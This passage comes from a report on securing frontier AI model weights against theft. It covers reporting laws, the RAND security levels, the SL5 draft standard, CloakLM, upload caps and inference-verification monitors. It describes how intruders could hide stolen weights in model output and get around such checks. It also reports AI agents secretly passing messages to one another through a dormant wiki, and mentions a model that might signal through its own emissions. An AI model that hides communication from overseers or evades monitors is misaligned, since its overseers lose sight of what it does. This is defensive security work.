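Then a criminal gang uses the stolen model to attack a hospital in Germany, and a patient dies. The company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March that the gang used its model. The theft has now resulted in a death, and neither state's definition limits where the death must occur. More notices fall due:

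| Deadline | Notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 23 March | Warning, if other patients are in imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority, under both state laws |
| Wednesday 24 March | Report, if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible | AI Office |
| Thursday 25 March | Critical safety incident | DIGIT, New York |
| Thursday 1 April | Report on the death | AI Office |
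| Tuesday 6 April | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, California |

The company's home state learns of the theft last, nine weeks after it happened. If the company never connected the attack with its model, it would not have to tell either state. It might also dispute that the theft "resulted in" the death, for example by blaming the hospital's security.

If the intruder had taken a model still in testing, the company could have argued that it was not legally required to send even the first EU notice. In that case, it might not have had to tell any government in the first three weeks after discovering the theft.

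### What the thresholds leave out

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the state laws for requiring harm before an incident must be reported. They argue that governments need reports to judge whether an incident is dangerous, so it makes little sense to demand proof of danger first. They would make the theft of a model reportable even if it has caused no harm. They also note that Illinois has adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident as California and New York.

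A defender of the thresholds could reply that big companies constantly deal with minor security breaches. If every employee who opened the wrong folder counted as "unauthorised access", officials would receive more reports than they could review. Each report also describes a weakness that other attackers could exploit, so the state office receiving it has to keep it secure.

These reasons justify a narrow duty, but not waiting for an injury before requiring a report. Legislators could limit the duty to cases where a company confirms, or has good reason to believe, that someone has copied weights to a place outside its control. Such reports should be rare, given how few leaks have been documented. The injury threshold also works worst against the most capable thieves, because a spy service that uses a stolen model for research or planning may never cause an injury that anyone can trace to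 the model.

It also matters who receives the report, because a state emergency office cannot stop an engineer at an airport. Federal agents searched Linwei Ding's home the day before his flight to Beijing, and a 15-day reporting deadline would have been far too slow for that. Developers can call the FBI voluntarily, and most would have good reason to, but neither state law requires them to after a theft that has hurt nobody.

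Reporting duties also depend on the company noticing the incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW, and OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission. A company that can miss thousands of public posts by its own software could also miss a carefully concealed theft of its model.

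The state laws apply only to developers, not to everyone who holds a copy of a model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company that only hosts or licenses someone else's model is not a frontier developer. If thieves took weights from a rented data centre and somebody died as a result, the developer would have to report it, but these laws would not require the data centre's operator to tell the developer. The developer therefore needs to write that duty into the contract.

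### Copies in government and classified facilities

Lawful transfers create more copies for someone to guard. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. It then delivered a copy of o3 to Los Alamos by hand, and the model later ran on a classified network there.

Carrying the drives by hand keeps the weights off public networks, but the drives then need secure custody in transit and at handover. The company and the laboratory need a record of which drives left, who carried them and what happened to them afterwards. Comparing the file's hash before and after the journey would show whether anyone had altered the file, but not whether anyone had copied it.

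After installation, the laboratory's security rules govern the copy. Staff need clearances, and a drive once connected to a classified system normally has to stay under classified protection, so the weights generally cannot be moved back out. The laboratory is probably better protected than most commercial data centres, because it already guards nuclear secrets against the same foreign spies.

The developer gives up much of its control in return, because it cannot monitor a model's use on an isolated network or switch the model off remotely. It has to rely on its contract and the government's honesty. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use shows that the two sides may disagree about what the contract should allow.

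California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause could stop a developer from reporting a theft of model weights from a government site to the state. Secrecy may be sensible during an investigation, but it would leave the government to judge how well it had protected the weights.

### Copies in overseas data centres

A developer that runs a closed model in a foreign data centre has to put the weights there, at least in the memory of the chips. The Gulf is the most prominent case. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The American operators would partly control day-to-day access, but the UAE would have authority over the buildings, the power supply and many of the workers.

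The US government has controlled such projects mainly through the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, whose full terms Commerce did not publish. An American company now usually needs no licence to send model weights to the buildings that house these chips, because BIS has repealed the licence requirement for weights and the storage conditions attached to it. Conditions on the chips may still protect the weights indirectly, for example by restricting who can enter the site.

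Companies have also agreed security conditions with each other. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave security assurances to their governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Reuters reported that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access, to protect its technology. A private contract can set stricter conditions than the law, but after a theft the main remedies are money or ending the partnership, which do not recover the weights.

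A large site also holds many copies of a model. At about 280 gigabytes of memory per chip, 35,000 GB300s could hold some 3,500 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, if the memory held nothing else, including the text being processed. Counting copies is impractical at that scale, so the operator has to control the people, drives and network connections that could carry a copy out. A developer that doubts the operator or the host government can keep its newest model in its home country and serve foreign customers over the internet. Replies would take slightly longer, and some governments would object to their data leaving the country, but the weights would stay where the developer can check the security itself.

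## Security levels, buildings, staff and hardware

California lets each developer decide how well to protect its weights, and the EU asks for "adequate" protection. Whether protection is adequate depends on which attackers it must keep out. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should keep out. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 sets requirements at the top level for networks, buildings, staff, suppliers and chips. Companies cannot fully meet it yet because the AI chips on sale lack some of the features it requires.

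### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, the researchers compiled a list of ways to steal weights. They kept a method if they found evidence that someone had used it on a real system, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The final 38 methods fall into nine categories:

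- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The researchers then graded attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. Experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. The researchers used these scores to help assign defences to security levels. For example, if only criminal groups and stronger attackers could feasibly use a method, the defence against it first appears at SL3. Eight methods were probably feasible only for states, so a company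 that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but not about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Each score refers to a single operation, and a determined state can try again. If each attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding, ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

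### What each level must withstand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the five grades of attacker in their study of research techniques. The table combines those grades with some of the protections that RAND lists for weights.

| Level | Attackers to stop | Rough capacity | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
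| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Central storage, few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme |
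| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption that protects weights in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

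Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The attackers considered at SL5 have a hundred times the budget of those at SL4, so a company that can stop most state espionage may still be far from SL5. The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be one in four at SL3, one in 16 at SL4 and one in 256 at SL5. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If a single administrator can switch off six of the eight layers, the company effectively has two.

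Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Better encryption, for example, does not stop a bribed engineer who has the key. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company could not secure the weights without cutting that number to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them would ease this conflict.

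In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a complete standard. Work on formal standards has followed. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda NIST published for a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI.

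### The draft standard and its assumed attacker

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, is a non-profit project founded in March 2025 with about 100 technical specialists taking part, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues assume the SL5 attacker in the table above, whose 1,000 experts know techniques years ahead of published research and can use networks and access their state has built up over decades.

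A defender facing such an attacker has to expect some defences to fail. The draft therefore relies heavily on physical separation and on protections built into hardware, which should hold even if the attacker has taken over some of the software. It also protects more than the weights, because an attacker could use stolen research software to build a similar model, poison a model's input data, or distil its answers.

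The draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use it can see what is new. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company that followed it fully would still need most of the ordinary controls of a high-security organisation.

### An isolated network

The air gap surrounds everything the company uses to develop and train a protected model and run it internally, so a hacker abroad has no direct connection through which to copy the weights. The network may link several sites, such as a research office in San Francisco and a distant data centre. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

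Because paying customers need a model they can reach online, this design suits only models that a company keeps for its own research.

Even an isolated laboratory needs data and code from outside. The company holds this material in a physically separate area, screens it automatically and has people review anything suspicious. The screening must catch both ordinary malware and text or images designed to manipulate an AI model, for instance into sabotaging research. Thiergart and colleagues accept that nobody can yet screen material reliably against a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a leading state, however many encryption devices it passes through.

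### Weight enclaves and training across sites

To reach the model weights, an intruder on the isolated network, or a researcher who works on it, still has to get into a weight enclave. Because enclaves run only tested and signed code, nobody can write and run programs there interactively. Other code, including experiments written by AI models, can run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

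The enclave's safety depends on how good the testing is. A reviewer might approve a program that does slightly more than it should, and a company automating its research would have a lot of code to check. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can also design code to deceive AI reviewers, which the company might be tempted to use.

Enclaves in different buildings have no direct network connection to each other, so the company has to move large files between them on encrypted drives. Nobody can then steal the weights by tapping a cable between two cities, but the company has to guard the drives in transit.

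This rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. If a training run needed 10,000 exchanges between two sites and a courier could make one trip a day, the exchanges would take about 27 years. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, one exchange a day during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make training across sites infeasible, and they invite other solutions. A company could put all its chips on one site, but it would need enough electricity there.

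### Buildings

The draft borrows the rules for classified rooms in Intelligence Community Directive 705. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and so are windows unless safety rules require them. When sensitive material is out in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

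Red Zones have filtered power supplies and shielding against leaked radio signals, from which a well-equipped spy nearby can sometimes recover data. The racks that hold protected models have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The rack shielding also guards against an advanced model that learns to send messages by varying its own emissions.

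These measures make it much harder to break in, eavesdrop or steal a server. They do less to stop an employee from carrying out a small drive in a pocket, which the entrance vestibule would not detect. RAND adds routine device inspections at SL5, and data-transfer rules strict enough that even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

Another weakness is that the company approves its own building. Its security chief may be under pressure to open a data centre that loses money every day it stands empty, whereas a government accreditor has no financial interest in the result. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of self-certification as an open question. An outside assessor, like the one BIS's 2025 rule required for weights stored abroad, would make the approval more credible.

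### Two-person rules

Under the two-person rule, no one may be in a Red Zone alone, and two people must approve any sensitive operation on protected weights or their encryption keys. At least one of the two approvers must belong to the highest vetting tier. The company can enforce joint approval by splitting a key between them, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone.

Suppose 30 people can approve such operations and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state. There is a 26% chance that at least one of them does, but only a 3.6% chance that at least two do. Changing the pairs at random helps further, because two accomplices cannot count on being paired.

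The calculation assumes that the state recruits people independently. But a recruiter who knows about the two-person rule will look for a second person, perhaps a friend of the first. The rule can also fail if busy colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, or if a hacker takes over both accounts. In an emergency, it can delay a company that may need to act before it can find a second person.

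### Five tiers of staff vetting

The tiers address the risk from people who have authorized access. Each job gets a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, depending on its access to protected models and critical systems. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate work, and level 5 covers the custodians of the model weights.

Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire modelled on the form for US security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

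Employees' obligations grow with the security level. From level 3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From level 4, they also give notice of travel, and at level 5 they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company also monitors custodians' use of its systems far more closely than that of other staff.

Vetting depends on a spy, or someone vulnerable to blackmail, leaving signs that an investigator can find. A private company is unlikely to find them if a skilled intelligence service has prepared the person's story. It can search only the records it can legally access, and it may have no good way to check what someone did while living abroad. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as the strongest feasible private imitation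 of government clearances, and say companies may need help from the state.

The US government may help AI companies vet their staff. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and Just Security reports that it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help. An agency could warn a company that an applicant is a known risk, something no private investigator could learn. But companies that rely on government checks may find it harder to employ foreign researchers. Government clearances are also fallible, and RAND's examples of severe breaches include some at several US intelligence agencies.

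### Suppliers

Controls on a company's own staff don't stop someone from tampering with a server before it is delivered. RAND recommends that companies secure the whole supply chain from SL3 upwards, including the air conditioners. The SL5 draft requires a list of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, regular checks on them, and contracts that hold subcontractors to the same security requirements. Staff inspect critical components before use, for example with X-rays. If no supplier of a critical part is trustworthy enough, the company may have to develop the part itself.

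The company tests a sample of each delivery of AI chips before accepting it. This works well for finding a fault in every chip but poorly for finding tampering with only a few. If an attacker had altered 10 chips in a batch of 10,000, a random test of 100 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Even a tested chip may contain a change that the test was not designed to find.

Buying from several suppliers also helps, so that an attacker cannot compromise everything through one of them, but companies have little choice of AI chip supplier. *CloakLM* cites an estimate that Nvidia has about 92% of the AI chip market. A company that has to use Nvidia's chips has to trust Nvidia, the factories that make the chips and the firms that deliver them.

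### Chips that keep the weights to themselves

Encryption protects a file of weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. While they are decrypted, an administrator of the host computer or a hacker who controls it may be able to read them. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that prevent this by blocking the host's access to the decrypted weights. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for regular use in 2024.

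Under the SL5 draft, a chip would handle protected weights as follows:

1. The chip proves its identity and shows which software it has started, using a key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The weights arrive encrypted.
3. The chip blocks the host computer from the memory it is about to use, then decrypts the weights and calculates.
4. It encrypts everything that leaves before it lets the host back in.

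Chips also encrypt the data they send to each other, accept only signed programs and resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing their secrets when someone opens them. A thief who took over the host, tapped a cable or carried off a server would get only encrypted data.

Current chips do part of this. In a joint paper, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs distinguish AI chips with built-in support for confidential computing from designs that extend a processor's protected area to the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues object that even Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host's main processor for memory isolation and code checks. They want the AI chip to control both itself. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attack, which a state with access to the building could attempt.

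Approved programs leave another gap, because a compromised host might combine several small operations, each harmless on its own, in a way that leaks data. The draft suggests that chips could check that operations run in an approved order, or that companies could allow only larger programs that they have verified as a whole. Nobody yet knows how well either would work for training and research. The scheme also depends on the manufacturer, because someone who altered the chip in the factory could get around every other protection.

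### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

Many companies run models on rented chips without confidential computing. According to *CloakLM*, a June 2026 study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, confidential computing slows answers by about 10–20%. The technology controls who may read a chip's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would take too long. So someone with physical access to the hardware might still copy them.

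Standard software makes such a copy easy to interpret, because it stores the weights in long, orderly blocks. CloakLM is a program that removes this order and needs no new hardware. It works in three ways:

- It fills spare capacity on the connection between the host and the chip with dummy traffic, which slows any bulk copying.
- It loads the layers of the model in random order.
- It scatters the weights across separate pages of memory, and can move them again from time to time.

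The legitimate program keeps a map of where each piece of the model is stored in memory, so the model runs as usual. An outsider who copies the memory gets the pieces without the map.

The researchers tested CloakLM on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Under standard software, more than 90% of the memory ranges they examined were in unbroken physical order, and CloakLM cut this to below 3%. In a simulated theft, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but not even 64 megabytes when CloakLM was running. The dummy traffic also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

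CloakLM caused no measurable delay in answering, apart from a pause of 1.5 to 3 seconds whenever it rearranged the memory. It added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 35.5 seconds to that of the largest, or a little over one second per billion weights. At that rate, a model as large as Kimi K3 would take almost an hour longer to load, though a company loads the model only when it starts the service.

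The tests are less convincing against a state than against an ordinary criminal. Eight hours is very little for an attacker who has years. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages of memory, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ orders. Trying them all is hopeless, but an expert might find a method that doesn't need to. The researchers tested a second kind of attack only in simulation and on a small image classifier, not on a language model. They say they want to make theft more expensive and do not promise secrecy.

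CloakLM also works only if the host computer is trustworthy. A hacker who controls the host, or an administrator who can read the map, defeats it. The SL5 chip requirements are meant to handle such attacks, so a company could use CloakLM to make hardware theft harder while it waits for chips that meet those requirements, but not as a substitute for them.

### Why the task force aims for 2028 or 2029

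In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3. These companies cannot put the missing parts of SL5 in place at short notice. Chip security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before the manufacturer finalises it for production. Shielded buildings take a long time to plan and build. A vetting programme needs trained investigators and legal advice before it can approve its first custodian.

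The task force chose its date with these delays in mind and expects automated AI research at around the same time. If the necessary chips take three years to develop, a company that waits until 2028, when it has a model worth protecting at SL5, would have to leave the model exposed or unused until 2031. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to do the slow work now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If the dangerous models never arrive, a company will have spent money on unneeded preparations but avoided the daily inconvenience of working under SL5 rules.

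The task force's team is already building mock SL5 data centres with frontier companies, according to MATS, an AI safety research programme. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to develop the hardware, software, vetting and facilities. He wants to give companies and the government the option of SL5 rather than impose it everywhere. A national programme could help most with vetting and chips, the problems a single company is least able to solve.

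A more limited kind of SL5 facility may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argued that proven technology is now good enough to build special data centres that would protect finished models against the most capable states. These would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND's conclusion in 2024 was much less hopeful.

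The drawbacks are that the software stays fixed, few people can enter and the connections are very limited. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a government that wants to run one model for a small group of officials, but not a laboratory that changes its code every day. The developer would also have to train the model somewhere else first, and a spy could steal it there.

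## Limiting and checking the data that leaves

The defences described so far try to keep thieves away from the weights, and any of them can fail. A cap on outbound data still works after an intruder has taken over the computers that hold the model. Because the weights are a very large file and the model's useful output is small, the connection out of the building can be slow enough that copying the weights would take months or years, even if nobody notices the intruder. A public service needs a faster connection, so its owner also has to check whether the answers going out contain hidden data.

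### The arithmetic of a cap

The time it takes to copy a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time = file size in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. To make copying take a year, the company would have to limit the connection to about 250 kilobits per second.

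A year's delay would make most thefts pointless, because open-weight models tend to catch up with the best closed ones in about three to seven months.

The cap has to cover all the company's connections together. Ten links at 250 kilobits per second each would let the file out in about five weeks. An intruder may also be able to compress the weights, which would shorten these times, so the cap needs a safety margin.

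Several people seem to have thought of upload limits independently, but Greenblatt (2024) did much to popularise them in *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He argued that a limit on uploads is relatively simple to enforce, even on computers that an attacker fully controls. He gave the method about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even if it didn't achieve that. He said he was not a security expert, so these figures are only rough guesses.

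### How much text fits through

Only outbound data counts towards the cap, so users can still send a model long documents. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 240,000 bits. The table shows how many of these users each connection could serve if the users spread their requests evenly over the day.

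| Permitted rate | Time to copy one terabyte | Text users served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 360 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 36 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 360,000 |
| 250 kilobits per second | 1 year | 90,000 |

A cap that delays theft for a year would therefore suit a research laboratory or a government department, but not a public chatbot. A chatbot with 100 million users would need about 280 megabits per second, and an intruder who could use all of that bandwidth would have copied the file out in eight hours.

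Greenblatt was more hopeful about a company's most capable model. He reasoned that if customers used it so much that its output was much larger than its weights, the company would probably do better to spend more on training a larger model. He imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for everyone on Earth. If the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the eight billion books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size.

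That level of compression was optimistic. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in a small experiment, but 0.1 bits seemed unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. Greenblatt later noted that companies had moved towards smaller models, which weakens the case for caps. But models now do much of their reasoning in text that the user never needs to receive, which strengthens it.

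Better compression of answers would let a company set a stricter cap on outgoing data without turning users away. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. The sender and the receiver both have a small language model that predicts the text, so the sender transmits only what the small model fails to predict. With small models adapted to particular topics, this method reduced chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size as a plain list of tokens. Asking the large model to rewrite its answer more concisely before compression brought this down to 3 or 4% on competition mathematics problems.

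They also tried a more extreme arrangement, in which the large model sends no text. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model replies with ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. A connection of 250 kilobits per second could carry 25,000 such replies per second.

Depending on the test, this method fixed 7% to 72% of the answers that the small model had got wrong and the large one could get right. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. On primary-school mathematics problems, it fixed 19% of its errors alone and 23% with help. The large model was also given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen in real use. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a company could serve customers this way.

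### The cap in the draft SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts a hardware cap on the data leaving each weight enclave. The company also monitors traffic, looks for hidden messages and tests whether data can get out, but the cap is the last resort and should hold even if these measures all fail.

The draft states that the cap assumes a protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it is not, the company needs other controls. The assumption is reasonable for a model that plans experiments and reports results, but less so for one that writes training data for other models, because a trillion tokens of text take up about two terabytes. That text would have to stay in the enclave or leave on an encrypted drive.

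To stay below the cap, a company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. It can also remove the model's reasoning from each answer, or combine many results into a summary before sending them out. The protected model could send out only the plan of an experiment, and a less capable model outside could write the code.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the rate open, since it depends on the model's size and how long the company wants to delay a thief. The choice will probably cause arguments inside companies, because researchers often want to download large logs and test results, and a rate low enough to delay a thief for a year may also make researchers wait. Even so, companies including Anthropic have begun to use such caps.

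### Checking answers by recomputing them

A company that serves the public cannot slow its connection enough to stop a thief, but it can keep the thief from using most of the connection's capacity. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume that an intruder controls the inference server, which runs the model for customers. The server has to send out answers, so the intruder could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary-looking text, a practice known as steganography.

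Simple filters can catch crude attempts, such as long strings of numbers or text to which a language model assigns very low probability. They are much less useful against data hidden in fluent prose. The proposed check instead compares what the server sent with what it should have sent.

This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers comes from a random number generator, and the company can record its starting value, called the seed. Suppose the model gives the word "large" a probability of 60% and "big" 40%. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "large" if the number is below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.3, the server should send "large". If it sends "big", either an error occurred or the answer was changed on purpose.

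The check works as follows:

1. A separate server records every request and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and works out which token the seed called for at every position.
4. Security staff investigate answers that differ too much from the expected ones.

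Checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it, because the inference server has to produce the answer one token at a time, while the verification server already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that processing the tokens together typically makes three to five times better use of the hardware on short texts.

The company can also check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. A sample of about 12,500 would have the same chance of including at least 100. Even the larger sample is very small for a service that sends hundreds of millions of messages a day, but the check still has to detect the hidden data in it. Checking a sample afterwards also cannot recover data that has left. A company could hold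 each answer until it passes a check, but this would require more computing and slow down replies.

### The randomness that remains

Even an honest server does not always produce the expected token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips add up huge quantities of numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are handling at the time.

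These differences are tiny and usually don't affect which token is sent, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In the example above, if the random number is 0.5999, a slight change in the probability of "large" could make an honest server send "big". The check has to allow such cases, and an intruder could hide data among them.

In the tests by Rinberg and colleagues, only about 2% of tokens were open to this kind of doubt. Variation depends heavily on the software and the load. When the researchers sent the same request with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine.

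### How much the check reduced leakage

The researchers calculated the most that any intruder could hide without failing the check, rather than simulating a theft. If the check would accept only one token at some position, the intruder can hide nothing there. If it would accept n tokens, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits, so two acceptable tokens give one bit. With no check, the intruder could choose from a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which gives about 17 bits.

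The tests used two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion weights, and 500 requests from real chatbot users. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the check cut the possible leakage to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or under 0.1 bits per token, so a thief would need more than 200 times as long to get the model out. It wrongly flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens.

For a service that sends out one terabyte a day, the check would raise the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, because the intruder could use only about 5 gigabytes of each day's traffic. That is equivalent to a connection of about 460 kilobits per second, so the check could give a busy public service roughly the protection of a strict cap. However, Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown fell to a factor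 of between 60 and 118 when someone chose the inputs to work against the check.

The calculation also depends on several conditions:

- The intruder has not taken over the verification server or altered the records.
- Nobody outside the verification system can predict which answers it will check.
- The intruder cannot choose the seeds.
- Every outgoing message answers a real request.
- The server has no other way to send signals, such as varying the timing of its replies.

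These conditions are hard to meet because an intruder skilled enough to take over the inference server may try to take over the verification server next. But the verification server is easier to protect because it doesn't have to be fast, its software can be simple, and it needs to send out little more than the result of its check. The company could run it on separate hardware under a different team.

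### False alarms

A typical answer has hundreds of tokens, so even a low false-alarm rate per token can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of legitimate 500-token answers would contain at least one if the errors were independent. A service that checked a million such answers a day would wrongly flag about 50,000 of them.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, studied this problem in four models. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that differed from the recomputed one. They then used the 2025 paper's rule to raise an alarm at the first token in its most serious category. It raised a false alarm in nearly every series of 250 honest answers and completely missed one type of simulated leak. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 2025 paper left each company to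 decide how to combine the warnings.

Their own method combines evidence from many answers. The company first measures how often honest answers contain differences of various sizes, since rounding easily explains a near-tie but rarely a large gap. The monitor's score starts at 1, rises when large differences appear more often than expected, and falls when they don't. An alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

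It raised no false alarms in the tests. When the simulated intruder did not know the seeds, it caught every leak, usually within 6 to 14 answers. It did worse when the intruder knew them, missing some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within the 250 answers of each test. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep the seeds secret.

The 1% limit holds only while the service resembles the one the company measured. The company may have to measure again when it updates the software or when customers' requests change. Both happen often at AI companies, so keeping the monitor accurate would take regular work.

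### Very large services

A small leak per token adds up when a company produces enough tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, hidden data could leave at 40 megabits per second, fast enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip runs at full capacity and the intruder controls every answer, but it shows that a 200-fold slowdown is not enough for the largest services.

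The best remedy would be to remove the leftover randomness. Two servers with the same hardware and software can already produce identical results if they process the same requests in the same groups. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results however the server groups requests, supposedly with little loss of speed. The verification server could then reject every token that differed, leaving the intruder almost no room to hide anything. But the company would have to record how it processed each request in much more detail.

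Cankaya and colleagues designed their system for international agreements on AI, so that an inspector could check that nothing undeclared had left a data centre. A device on the outgoing cables would record a fingerprint of all the traffic. It would also overwrite unused parts of each data packet and send packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the unused parts nor the timing could carry a message. The inspector could later ask for the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility recompute it. Nobody has built and tested the full device, and it would work only if the data centre had no other connection to the outside.

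### What can still get out

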